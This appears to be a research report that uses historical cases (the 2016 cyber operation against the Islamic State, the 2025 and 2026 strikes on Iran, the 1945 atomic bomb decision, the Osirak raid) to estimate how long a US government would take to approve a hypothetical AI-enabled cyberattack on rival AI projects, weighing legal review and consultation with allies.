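The 2016 operation against the Islamic State's propaganda is a closer match for the laboratory's plan. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, wanted to break into the accounts the group used to publish videos and magazines, lock its members out and delete their files. *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) dates the main steps from declassified papers. The military ordered a task force created on May 5. Planners finished a concept of operations, which set out the goals and methods, on September 12. Authorization came on November 8, 57 days after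 the concept and a little over six months after the order for the task force.

Before a mission like Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY, planners needed a legal review, an assessment of the political and military consequences, and an estimate of what intelligence the attack might gain or lose. They also sent the plan to the Justice Department, and other agencies had a formal right to object. According to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, the interagency review ended with formal objections that the commander could not fully resolve with other officials and took to the defense secretary, as the rules required. The Deputies Committee and the Principals Committee then held a series of meetings and changed the plan before the secretary approved it.

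Journalists have described some of the objections, which the declassified papers leave out. The servers were in about 35 countries, many of them American allies, and the FBI and CIA opposed attacking them without telling those governments, according to The Defense Post's *US cyber war against ISIS faced bureaucratic hurdles, newly declassified documents reveal*. Other officials worried about losing foreign help in terrorism investigations. Ash Carter, the defense secretary at the time, later complained that intelligence agencies "tended to delay or try to prevent" the use of cyber weapons because they wanted to keep collecting information, as CyberScoop's *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains* recounts.

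These objections were mostly about policy. The legal process mattered because it gave each agency a chance to raise them, and someone then had to reach an agreement with the agency or overrule it. Cyber Command complained that the negotiations took so long that it could not carry out part of the operation as designed. The passage identifying that part is redacted.

The 57 days are longer than the 40 that the laboratory has for all its decisions, but they include ordinary planning, such as choosing targets. The public papers do not show when agencies raised or withdrew objections. The operation was also the most complex cyberattack Cyber Command had carried out, so officials were working out some of the rules as they went. In 2018 the Trump administration replaced the approval process with one that officials describe as much quicker.

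An attack on foreign AI projects could run into the same objections. American spies would probably already have access to some of the target networks, and wiping the servers would end that access. So the agencies that knew most about the rival would have a strong reason to ask for more time.

### Notice to Congress in June 2025

The United States struck three Iranian nuclear sites on the evening of June 21, 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the administration notified members of Congress "after the planes were safely out". *Did Trump violate War Powers Act by bombing Iran nuclear sites?* (Jacobson, 2025) cites a CNN report that Republican leaders knew of the strikes beforehand but Democrats did not. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, learned of the attack from President Trump's social media post.

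Trump sent the formal report on June 23, within the 48-hour limit. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders on United States Military Operations in Iran* (Trump, 2025), he justified the attack on the grounds of vital national interests and the collective self-defense of Israel. He cited his constitutional authority as commander in chief and described the strike as "limited in scope and purpose", wording that closely follows the Office of Legal Counsel's test.

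Himes called the attack a clear violation of the Constitution, but courts usually refuse to decide such disputes. Members of both parties had introduced resolutions before the strikes that would have required a vote, but Congress had not acted on them in time, so it did not delay the decision. Congress would probably have even less chance to intervene before an AI attack, because there might be no visible crisis to prompt a resolution.

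### How much the law slows a president

Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once ran the Office of Legal Counsel, thinks the law hardly restrains a president who wants to use force. After the United States attacked Iran again in 2026, he wrote in *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, published in Executive Functions, that "there are no effective legal limitations within the executive branch", only political ones. He had already argued in *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional?*, also in Executive Functions, that the office's opinions put no meaningful limit on attacks with aircraft and long-range missiles. Each new opinion extends the president's power a little further, and the next one builds on it. A cyberattack would put fewer Americans at risk than an air strike, so it might be even easier to justify.

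The timing of the government's public arguments gives some support to this view. The 2026 war with Iran began on February 28, and the 60-day limit expired on May 1. Days before that deadline, the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, released a statement defending the war, according to The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades*. He argued that the new attacks were part of a conflict ongoing since at least June 2025, as Jewish Insider's *Trump administration memo details legal case for Iran war, cites Israeli request* (2026) reported. Government lawyers may well have given similar advice in private before the war. The Office of Legal Counsel's memo on a proposed operation in Venezuela, for example, is dated December 23, 2025, eleven days before American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro.

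Others think that government lawyers do restrain presidents. A commentary on Just Security objected to a newspaper headline's claim that the bin Laden memos gave the raid "legal cover", and argued that the lawyers were really trying to keep the operation within the law. They did affect some details. They told the commandos to accept a surrender if they safely could, and they insisted that someone ask Saudi Arabia whether it wanted the body before the navy buried it at sea.

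The law influenced how the United States carried out the operation against bin Laden much more than whether or when it did so. There is no sign that the lawyers ruled out anything Obama wanted to do. They were prepared to approve bombing the compound, which would have killed dozens of civilians in the neighborhood. Obama rejected that option partly because of those deaths and partly because nobody could have proved afterwards that bin Laden was dead.

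An attack on Chinese AI projects would be harder to justify without a vote in Congress. The lawyers could call the 2025 strikes limited because Iran was unlikely to fight a long war over them. That argument would be weaker for a nuclear power that had just lost its most important technology, and a cautious Office of Legal Counsel might advise the president to ask Congress first. Congress authorized force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and took about three weeks to authorize it against Iraq in 2002. Either timeline would fit within the laboratory's 40 days, but a public debate would alert China, which could then disconnect its servers. A president who wanted surprise would therefore have a strong incentive to look for lawyers who thought a vote unnecessary.

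Legal review alone would probably take days or a few weeks if the president had already decided to act, and much of it could run alongside other preparations. It could take months if the president was undecided and agencies used the reviews to argue against the plan. These estimates may be too low, because they come only from operations that went ahead.

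## Consulting allies before acting

American law does not require a president to consult foreign governments before an attack, but the United States has sometimes promised allies a say, and it often needs their bases. Officials use the word "consultation" for four things. A president may tell an ally what is about to happen, may ask for advice and then ignore it, may have promised not to act without the ally's consent, or may need the ally's airfields, airspace or troops. An ally can veto the plan only if it has a right of consent or controls something the plan cannot do without. If a government can replace its ally's help, a refusal only changes the plan. In 2007, for example, Israel bombed a Syrian reactor itself after Washington declined to do it.

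### British consent to the atomic bomb

The United States needed Britain's consent to use the first atomic bombs. On August 19, 1943, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, signed the Quebec Agreement, which merged their countries' bomb projects. They promised not to use the weapon against anyone else "without each other's consent". In September 1944 they agreed that they might use it against Japan "after mature consideration".

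On April 30, 1945, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member of the joint committee that oversaw the atomic bomb project, told London that the Americans would soon need Britain's views on using the bomb. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) uses British archives to date Britain's response. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British side, asked Churchill for comments on May 2 and got a short reply on May 21. Anderson drafted instructions for Wilson the same day, but Churchill did not return them until June 18, with minor changes. On June 28 Wilson asked for final confirmation because the committee was due to meet the following week.

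Churchill initialed his approval on July 1, according to Hymans, or July 2, according to Ruane's *Winston Churchill, the atomic bomb and the end of the war*. On July 4 Wilson told the committee at the Pentagon that Britain agreed to using the bomb against Japan. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record that the committee "took note" of the two governments' agreement.

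The exchange took 65 days, 47 of them spent waiting for Churchill. He and Anderson discussed only the form of the consent. Hymans thinks Churchill was slow because he still regarded the bomb as a bigger version of existing explosives and did not change his mind until July 22, when he read the full report of the first test. Churchill was also dealing with the German surrender and a general election. He had kept the project secret from most of his cabinet, so nobody else could object or hurry him. The wait did not delay the bombing, since the Americans did not test a bomb until July 16.

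Ruane argues that the American request was "more a diplomatic courtesy" than a duty. By June 1, more than a month before Wilson gave his answer, American officials had chosen the target for the first bomb without asking Britain. Churchill's aides had discovered that the Quebec Agreement did not bind Truman, Roosevelt's successor. *What's the Context?* (2015), by the UK government's official historians, similarly concludes that the Americans made the major decisions and that Britain did not intend to oppose them.

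The Americans did ask for British agreement, however, and they put the answer on the agenda of a formal meeting. The State Department's editors describe that agreement as "required". Still, by July 1945 the request was probably little more than a courtesy. Nobody can know what Truman would have done if Churchill had refused, but even Hymans, who thinks historians have neglected the British decision, finds it hard to imagine Britain vetoing a bombing that the Americans were determined to carry out.

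Britain may have had more influence a year earlier, when American thinking about the bomb was still unsettled. In 1944 Anderson and several other senior officials wanted to discuss international control of atomic weapons before anyone used one. They sent the physicist Niels Bohr to persuade Churchill, who spent much of their half-hour meeting talking to someone else. Hymans thinks these officials might have affected American policy if Churchill had let them try. If so, early advice could have achieved more than Britain's right to refuse at the end did.

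### Informing allies and asking them to join

Kennedy told most allied leaders about the missiles in Cuba on October 22, 1962, hours before his televised speech. French President Charles de Gaulle asked the American envoy, Dean Acheson, whether he had come to inform or consult him. Acheson admitted he had come to inform, and de Gaulle supported Kennedy anyway. Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, had about two hours' notice. He waited two days before formally raising the alert level of Canadian forces, which shared the air defense of North America with the United States. Telling allies so late did not delay Kennedy's decision, but it probably delayed some of the help he wanted afterwards.

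NATO members invoked Article 5 of their treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, about a day after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They made this conditional on proof that the attack had come from abroad, and confirmed it on October 2 after American officials presented their evidence. Agreeing quickly was easier because Article 5 lets each country choose how to help, so the decision did not commit anyone to a particular operation. The United States began bombing Afghanistan on October 7, with British help but outside NATO's command.

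The alliance took much longer over Kosovo, where its members had to agree to attack a country themselves. NATO defense ministers asked for military options in June 1998, when Serbian forces were driving ethnic Albanians from their homes. Several governments doubted that bombing would be legal without approval from the United Nations Security Council, where Russia had a veto. The members authorized air strikes on October 13, then held back when the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, promised to withdraw some of his forces. The bombing began on March 24, 1999. Much of those nine months went into negotiating with Milošević, so disagreements among allies explain only part of the delay.

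The arguments continued during the 78 days of bombing. Allied governments reviewed the most sensitive targets, and France objected to some, including bridges in Belgrade. The American general in charge of the air campaign later complained that he had wanted to hit Belgrade hard on the first night. Delays after the order to act also use up the time a lead provides.

### The British vote on Syria

An ally can also delay an attack even when the president needs neither its consent nor its forces. On August 21, 2013, a chemical attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the American and British governments prepared to strike Syria in response. Prime Minister David Cameron recalled Parliament, which rejected his motion on August 29 by 285 votes to 272.

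The United States could have carried out the strikes alone, and France was still willing to join. But two days after the British vote, President Obama announced that he would first ask Congress for approval. Before either house held a final vote, the United States and Russia agreed on September 14 to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Obama later listed the British vote among his reasons for waiting, along with the presence of UN inspectors in Damascus and his own doubts about acting without Congress. The vote therefore contributed to a delay that allowed time to negotiate the agreement that replaced the attack.

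### Bases in the 2026 war with Iran

American bombers can use the British bases at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, and Fairford, in England, only with Britain's permission. Defense minister Carns says in *RAF Fairford* (2026) that the British government decides each request separately. In June 2025 Britain said it would have to approve any raid on Iran from Diego Garcia. The War Zone's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers’ Role* (2026) reports that Washington then told Britain about the coming strikes but never asked to use the base. The bombers flew from Missouri instead.

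In 2026 the United States asked to use British bases to attack Iran, and Britain refused. Helping with an attack that broke international law could have made Britain partly responsible, according to Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran anyway on February 28. Iran retaliated against countries across the region, and a day later Britain accepted a narrower request. In *PM statement on Iran*, Starmer (2026) said American forces could use the bases to destroy Iranian missiles "at source", but Britain would not join the offensive. On March 20 the government extended this permission to missile sites that threatened shipping, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026).

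The limits may have been hard to apply in practice. Chatham House pointed out that pilots were supposed to attack missiles aimed at the Gulf states but not those aimed at American forces. Permission can also depend on who is in office. The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran* reported that Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, approved the use of the bases again on similar terms.

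Spain refused outright to let American forces use its bases against Iran. Arab News' *Trump threatens to halt US trade with Spain over military bases* reports that the United States moved 15 aircraft out of Spain. Mexico Business News' *US Threatens Trade With Spain; Any Break Targets the EU* reports that about a dozen American refueling planes went to Germany and France. President Trump threatened to end trade with Spain, but there is no sign that the refusal delayed the campaign.

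Other allies learned of the attack too late to influence it. The German government said it received notice only that morning, and a French minister said France had known something would happen but not when (Ciobanu and McNeil, 2026, *European leaders call for resumption of U.S.-Iran talks*). Sixteen days later, Trump wanted allied warships to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route that Iran had closed. Germany's spokesman replied that the United States "did not consult us before this war", so the war was not a matter for NATO or Germany (McNeil and Cook, 2026, *The Iran war ‘is not NATO’s war’*).

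NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, conceded in April that the allies had been "a bit slow" to help in the Iran war, but said the attack had surprised them (Burg, 2026, *NATO Chief Says Allies Were Slow to Assist in Iran War*). Earlier notice might not have made much difference, since many European leaders disliked the war itself. Chancellor Friedrich Merz told German lawmakers there was "no convincing plan" for it to succeed (Arab News, *‘Not our war’*).

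Saudi Arabia stopped a US operation after it had started. On a Sunday in early May, Trump announced on social media that the US Navy would guide ships through the strait. The announcement surprised the Saudi government, which barred American aircraft from using Prince Sultan Airbase or Saudi airspace for the mission. A call between Trump and the crown prince did not settle the matter, according to an NBC report carried by Dawn. According to EnterpriseAM's *Renewed Iran hostilities strain Saudi-US relations*, Kuwait reportedly refused as well, and Trump paused the operation within 36 hours. Both countries lifted their restrictions days later, according to Nukta's *Saudi Arabia and Kuwait reverse curbs on bases that paused US mission*.

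Trump instead attributed the pause to a request from Pakistan and other countries and to the pursuit of a final agreement with Iran, according to Mediaite's *Trump Reportedly Backed Off Hormuz Plan After Angry Response From Allies*. Saudi Arabia has avoided confirming its refusal. If the American officials who described it are right, Saudi Arabia had more power than Spain because of geography. An official said in IntelliNews' *Saudi Arabia denied US access to bases* that planes could refuel from other European countries, but some routes around the Gulf had no alternative.

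Skipping consultation once may also make it harder to skip later. MEED's *GCC wrestles with costly compromise* suggests that Gulf governments could now demand consultation before any American attack that might bring retaliation on them. A president who wants to wait can also use an ally's advice as a reason. Madhani (2026) reported in *Trump backs off from new strikes on Iran* that Trump held off new strikes on August 1, saying that Middle Eastern allies had the outlines of a deal.

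### How much time consultation adds

| Kind of consultation | Likely delay before the order | Possible cost of skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| Informing an ally | Almost none | Slower help afterwards |
| Asking for advice | A few days, or longer if the president is undecided | Planners miss an objection that the ally would have raised |
| Asking for consent | Days if the ally's leader treats it as urgent; up to about two months if not | A broken promise, and less trust in the next one |
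| Asking for bases or forces | A day or two for a limited request to one government; months if many must join an attack | The operation may have to stop after it has begun |

These are rough estimates from a few cases, nearly all involving long-standing allies with established channels. Consultation can also overlap with other work, as it did in 1945.

### Allies and an attack on AI projects

A cyberattack launched from California doesn't need a foreign airbase, so a president could order the hypothetical laboratory's operation without asking anyone abroad. But Chinese AI companies also rent computers outside China, so officials could easily argue about whether to tell the host countries, as they did before Operation Glowing Symphony.

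The attacking model might run abroad. American companies have been building large data centers in the Gulf, and a host government that feared Chinese retaliation could cut off the power or demand a say in the decision. Information about the target may come from allied intelligence agencies, especially those of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share much of what they collect with the United States. These agencies often restrict how others may use their reports. If Washington ignored the restrictions, they might share less when it needed to know whether the attack had worked.

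Allies would matter most after the attack. China could replace its lost models unless it also lost access to advanced chips, whose supply chain runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it needed Japan and the Netherlands to do the same. They agreed in principle in January 2023, but the Japanese rules took effect only in July and the Dutch rules in September, almost eleven months after the American ones.

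Allies would probably agree faster in an emergency, but each government would still have its own laws to follow and companies to protect. Consulting them before the attack could use up much of the laboratory's 40 days, and every additional government would make a leak more likely. Waiting until afterwards would preserve the surprise but might give China months to buy replacements. A president might compromise by telling in advance only the one or two governments whose help the plan required.

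## The decision to use the atomic bomb in 1945

Britain agreed to the use of the atomic bomb before anyone had tested one, and American officials had made most of their own choices even earlier. By the time the test showed that the bomb worked, American officials had picked target cities, trained crews and ruled out a demonstration. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the test.

### From the first briefing to Nagasaki

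Harry Truman became president on April 12, 1945, when Franklin Roosevelt died. On April 25 he received his first full briefing on the bomb from Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project to build it. Stimson brought three pages on what the weapon might do to civilization, and Groves brought 23 on topics from uranium supplies to the plan of attack. Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." The meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein in *The Most Awful Responsibility*.

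Groves wrote that one type of bomb should be ready about August 1 and that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Makhijani writes that the first known discussion of a target took place much earlier, at a committee meeting in May 1943. By the end of 1944 the military had a list of possible targets and was training a squadron of B-29 bombers, according to an official U.S. Army history. In February 1945 commanders chose the Pacific island of Tinian as the squadron's base.

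| Date in 1945 | Event | Days before or after the test |
|---|---|---|
| April 25 | Stimson and Groves brief Truman | 82 before |
| April 27 | The Target Committee meets for the first time | 80 before |
| May 9 | The Interim Committee meets for the first time | 68 before |
| May 28 | The Target Committee picks Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata | 49 before |
| June 1 | The Interim Committee recommends using the bomb without warning | 45 before |
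| June 6 | Stimson takes the recommendation to Truman | 40 before |
| June 21 | The Interim Committee confirms its advice | 25 before |
| July 16 | Scientists test a bomb in New Mexico (the Trinity test) | 0 |
| July 25 | Stimson and General George Marshall approve the order to bomb | 9 after |
| July 26 | The United States, Britain and China issue the Potsdam Declaration | 10 after |
| August 6 | Hiroshima | 21 after |
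| August 9 | Nagasaki | 24 after |
| August 10 | Truman halts further atomic bombing | 25 after |

The Target Committee, made up of air force officers and scientists from the project, wanted a city at least three miles across that earlier raids had not badly damaged, so that the blast would have its full effect. They ranked Tokyo low because it was "practically all bombed and burned out". At their last meeting, on May 28, they agreed to aim at the center of the chosen city and to ignore its factories, most of which stood on the outskirts.

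Stimson chaired the Interim Committee, which had eight members, nearly all civilians. It was officially meant to advise on wartime controls, publicity and postwar policy, but it also discussed how to use the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014), Groves later said that its purpose was less to give advice than to show the public that the army had not decided alone. On June 1 the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, and targeting "a war plant surrounded by workers' homes". When Stimson reported this to Truman five days later, he added that he feared ordinary bombing would leave no intact city on which to show the new weapon's strength, and Truman "laughed and said he understood".

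In July Truman went to Potsdam, Germany, to meet Churchill and Stalin. Stimson received brief news of the Trinity test there within a day or so, and Groves's full report arrived by courier on July 21. Senior air force commanders did not want to drop the bomb on a city on spoken instructions alone, so on July 22 Marshall, the army's chief of staff, asked for a written order. Groves drafted it, Stimson and Marshall approved it on July 25, and Marshall's deputy in Washington signed it. It authorized the air force to bomb Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after about August 3 as the weather allowed, and to drop more bombs as they became ready. Truman never signed this or any other order to use the bomb, as Malloy (2009) points out in *Four Days in May*.

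The day after the order, the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration. They demanded Japan's unconditional surrender and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" but did not mention an atomic bomb. Japan's prime minister told reporters that his government would ignore the demand. Bad weather then delayed the first mission by a few days.

### Two ways to count the delay

The United States bombed Hiroshima 21 days after the Trinity test and 103 days after Truman's first briefing on the bomb. The last twelve of those days, between the order and the attack, were spent assembling the bomb and waiting for clear skies. Decision latency was therefore nine days if measured from the test to the order, or 91 days if measured from the briefing.

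The nine days between the Trinity test and the order to use the bomb may overstate the delay. The Trinity bomb used plutonium, like the one later dropped on Nagasaki, but the Hiroshima bomb had a simpler uranium design that nobody had tested. Its parts were still on their way to Tinian when Stimson and Marshall approved the order on July 25, so the government authorized the attack before it had a complete weapon to use.

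Officials could decide within nine days of the July 16 test because they had deliberated while engineers finished the bomb. The Interim Committee first met 43 days before it confirmed its recommendation on June 21. If the government had waited for the test before convening the committee, the same work at the same pace would have ended on August 28. The British answer, which took 65 days, would have come on September 19. Both governments would probably have moved faster with a working bomb and a war still going on, but it would have been hard to fit so much into nine days. Counting only from the test therefore understates how long the American government took to decide.

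Deliberating early also required a good forecast. In April Groves had predicted a uranium bomb by about August 1, and by July 30 its parts were on Tinian. The scientists had a fair idea of what the weapon would do, so a committee could usefully discuss targets in May. If the project had slipped by a year, much of this work would have been out of date, since the air force expected to have destroyed Japan's other major cities by January 1946.

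### What the separate committees missed

Working in parallel saved time, but the groups did not always know what the others had decided. On May 29 Marshall told Stimson that the first bomb might be used against a purely military target, such as a large naval base. If that failed, he suggested naming several manufacturing areas and warning people to leave them. Neither man knew that the Target Committee had voted for city centers the day before.

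On May 30, Stimson asked Groves for the committee's report. Groves tried to delay by saying he wanted to show it to Marshall first, but Stimson insisted, and he and Marshall rejected the three proposed cities. Stimson objected especially to Kyoto, Japan's old capital, which he had visited in the 1920s. He got Kyoto removed from the list, but Hiroshima and Niigata were put back on it.

The Interim Committee discussed targets the next afternoon, after Marshall had left for other business. Stimson said the attack could not concentrate on a civilian area, but agreed to a war plant surrounded by workers' houses. Groves was present but apparently did not mention that his planners meant to ignore the factories. Malloy thinks this silence, along with some self-deception, let Stimson believe he had approved a mainly military target. A single committee that met after the test might have noticed the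 contradiction, but the bombers would have had to wait for it to meet.

Secrecy caused a similar problem over surrender terms. On May 28 Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, urged Truman to let Japan know that it could keep its emperor. Stimson liked the idea. But when senior officials met the next day, several were not allowed to know about the bomb, so Stimson could not explain how it was connected to the surrender terms, and he postponed the question. He raised it again in July, but Truman and James Byrnes, the new secretary of state, refused to put such a promise in the Potsdam Declaration. Malloy considers May the best chance to settle the terms before the military plans became fixed. Historians disagree about whether Japan would have accepted such terms.

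### How officials handled the objections

Over lunch on May 31, the Interim Committee first considered a harmless demonstration of the bomb. Ernest Lawrence, one of four physicists on its scientific panel, suggested that the sight of an explosion might persuade Japan to surrender. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, others replied that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the bomb would lose its shock value if Japan were warned. The discussion continued into the afternoon session, but the committee did not change its mind.

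A group of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel Prize winner James Franck, then proposed in writing that the United States demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and make other countries distrust any American proposal for international control. Arthur Compton, who directed the laboratory, forwarded the Franck Report to Stimson on June 12, with his doubts attached. Compton also sat on the scientific panel, along with Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer. On June 16 the panel answered that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", though Oppenheimer admitted years later that its members "didn't know beans about the military situation".

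The Interim Committee endorsed the panel's answer on June 21, nine days after Compton had sent the Franck report. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) includes a summary of Franck's arguments that an aide, George Harrison, prepared for Stimson on June 26. Stimson may have read the report earlier, but the summary reached him after his committee had rejected Franck's arguments. There is no sign that Truman saw the report.

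Ralph Bard, the navy's under secretary and a member of the Interim Committee, supported the committee's advice on June 1 but later changed his mind. In a memo of June 27 (Bard (1945), in *Memorandum by Ralph A. Bard, Undersecretary of the Navy*), he asked that Japan be warned "two or three days in advance of use". He thought a warning would suit a humanitarian nation, and he suspected that Japan was looking for a way to surrender. Harrison passed the memo to Stimson the next day. The historian Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard also put his case to Truman, but the historian Barton Bernstein notes that Bard later denied it and that no such meeting appears in the White House appointment logs. Bard's proposal would have added very little time, and the objections to it were about surprise and the risk of failure.

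Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the American project, bypassed the committees by petitioning the president. He and 69 colleagues in Chicago had signed the petition by July 17, the day after the Trinity test. They asked Truman to use the bomb only if Japan refused detailed, published surrender terms, and only after he had weighed the moral questions himself. The petition went through Compton and an officer to Groves, who kept it until August. When it reached the War Department, Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum. Groves had spent part of July looking for grounds to act against Szilard.

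Even if Groves had not obstructed the petition and it had gone straight to Potsdam, Truman, who was in the middle of a conference about the future of Europe, would have had about a week to read it before the order to use the bomb went out. Franck's group had more time because they wrote before the test, but the people they had to persuade had already made a recommendation. Many of their colleagues agreed with them. In a poll of more than 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory, about two-thirds wanted a demonstration first, either on a military target or in an uninhabited place.

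### Whether Truman decided

Stimson wrote in a 1947 article that using the bomb was one of the gravest decisions the American government had made in recent years. The Army's history calls the final decision Truman's "and his alone". Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin are much more critical of the decision than Stimson was, but they also think that Truman made a real choice and that he chose the bomb over other kinds of diplomacy and warfare.

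Other historians doubt that there was any one decision. Malloy found no evidence that senior officials ever debated whether to use the bomb. They argued only about how, where and when. They also did not treat it as a substitute for an invasion, since they were preparing both. Bernstein writes that Truman never questioned the assumption that the bomb should be used, and Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, calls Truman's choice a decision "not to override previous plans". George Elsey, who worked for Truman, later said that the president could no more have stopped it "than a train moving down a track" (quoted in We Are The Mighty's *How a Truman staffer described the decision to drop the bombs*).

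In his recent book, Wellerstein gives Truman an even smaller role, arguing that he did not understand that Hiroshima was a city until after its destruction and did not know that a second bomb would follow so soon. His main evidence is Truman's journal for July 25, where Truman wrote that the target would be "a purely military one" and not women and children. Truman had just agreed with Stimson to spare Kyoto, and Wellerstein thinks he took this to mean that the military would spare cities in general. On July 24 Stimson had shown him a telegram that listed one bomb "of tested type" for around August 6 and another for around August 24. It left out the untested uranium bomb, so Truman could easily have expected more than two weeks between attacks.

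Wellerstein came to doubt the usual account because he found no contemporary evidence that Truman even saw the order of July 25, he told the American Institute of Physics in *Q&A* (Thomas, 2026). Most historians assume that Truman did see it, and Malloy thinks Stimson almost certainly discussed it with him. The lack of a record is fairly weak evidence that Truman didn't see the order, because he and Stimson met often at Potsdam and could have talked about it without anyone writing it down. Bernstein and the historian Richard Frank accept that Truman may have misunderstood the bomb's power, but think he may also have deceived himself about the target.

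If Wellerstein is right, the April 25 briefing did not complete the recognition stage for Truman. In that case, he knew that the bomb existed, how much it cost and roughly when it would be ready, but did not understand how his officials planned to use it. Stimson described the damage at Hiroshima to him on August 8. Nobody asked Truman to approve the next attack, because the existing order already covered it. On August 9, a crew that could not bomb Kokura bombed Nagasaki instead.

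On August 10 Groves reported that another bomb would be ready earlier than planned, for use after August 17. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids".

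Truman stopped the bombing four days after Hiroshima, which is hard to reconcile with Elsey's comparison to an unstoppable train. A simple instruction was apparently enough, and the generals obeyed even though some wanted to use the next bomb. Stopping was easier by then because Japan had offered that morning to surrender if the emperor kept his powers. In July, Truman would have had to overrule Stimson, Marshall and Byrnes and explain to the public why the government had spent two billion dollars on a weapon it did not use. Still, nothing in the procedure prevented him from stopping the plan then. He probably had the power to halt it all along but saw little reason to until he knew what the bomb had done.

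For most of the 103 days, Truman was not deliberating about the bomb. The figure is therefore more useful as a measure of how long a small group of officials took to agree on the details of something they already expected to do, and is a poor measure of how long a president needs to decide.

### Why 1945 was a fast case

The United States was already at war with Japan, so the decision skipped several stages that a peacetime attack would involve. No lawyer had to decide whether the president could use force, and American bombers had been burning Japanese cities since March. Every week of delay also meant more deaths in the fighting. Very few people knew about the bomb, and Truman apparently did not ask the military staffs whether to use it, so hardly anyone could object.

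The plan and the means of delivery also existed before the weapon did. The squadron had practiced for months, including flights with dummy bombs of the right shape. When Marshall asked for a written order on July 22, Groves could draft it quickly because he knew the cities, the unit and the earliest date.

An unexpected AI capability in peacetime would come without this preparation. In the invented case, nobody has spent the winter choosing targets or asking what the other side would do next. The 40 days available for all the decisions are fewer than the Interim Committee took to make and confirm a recommendation that nearly all its members favored from the start. The attack could be quicker to prepare because the laboratory's model would not need bombers or an island base. But someone would still have to explain to a president what the model would do, which would probably be harder than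 explaining the atomic bomb.

An AI project would also have less momentum toward an attack than the atomic bomb project had. The bomb had only one immediate use, and once the order had gone out, the attack would go ahead unless officials stopped it. A laboratory with a decisive AI model can sell it, study it or use it to build the next one, and no attack will happen unless its directors and the government agree on one.

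## Decisions to strike rival weapons programs

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a weapon. The closest precedents for an attack on a rival's AI projects are attacks on nuclear programs, because the attackers risked war over a future danger. Israel bombed unfinished reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and in February 2026 it joined Israel in a much larger attack on the country.

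| | Osirak, Iraq | Al-Kibar, Syria | Iran, 2025 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm intelligence | 1975, when France agreed to sell the reactor | Early March 2007, after suspicions in 2006 | 2009 or earlier for the Fordow plant | Already in hand |
| First serious discussion | 1977 or 1978 | March 2007 | Military planning from about 2009 | January or earlier |
| Decision in principle | October 1980 | March 2007 for the prime minister, August for the cabinet | About June 17 | Unclear |
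| Final order | June 5, 1981 | September 5, 2007 | June 20 or 21 | By February 28 |
| Strike | June 7, 1981 | Night of September 5–6, 2007 | June 21 | February 28 |
| What filled the time | Diplomacy, training, objections and a pause in work on the reactor | Checking the evidence, waiting for Washington and a dispute between ministers | Years of preparation, then talks with Iran | Moving forces and talks with Iran |

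### Osirak

Osirak was a French research reactor that Israel feared would produce plutonium for Iraqi bombs. Israel spent several years lobbying France, Italy and the United States to stop the project. In April 1979, intruders blew up the reactor's core three days before it was due to leave a French factory. The French suspected Israeli intelligence, according to Time's *Attack*. Israel also began planning an air raid in 1977 or 1978; Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* says 1978.

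In September 1980, an intelligence report warned that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small nuclear weapons within a year. Several Israeli ministers, including Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin, still opposed a raid because they expected it to damage relations with the United States. Prime Minister Menachem Begin won cabinet approval in principle in October. The vote is commonly said to have been ten to six, but Al Arabiya's *Prime Minister Netanyahu can’t fly solo in Israel to attack Iran* reports only one holdout.

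The raid came more than seven months later, after a series of false starts.

| Planned date | Why the raid did not go ahead |
|---|---|
| November 1980 | The Iran-Iraq War had driven away most of the French technicians, so Israel expected work on the reactor to stop |
| February 1981 | Yadin repeated his objections |
| March 1981 | Israel did not disclose the reason |
| May 10, 1981 | Shimon Peres, the opposition leader, knew of the plan and objected to the timing |
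| May 31, 1981 | Begin was due to meet the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, on June 4 |

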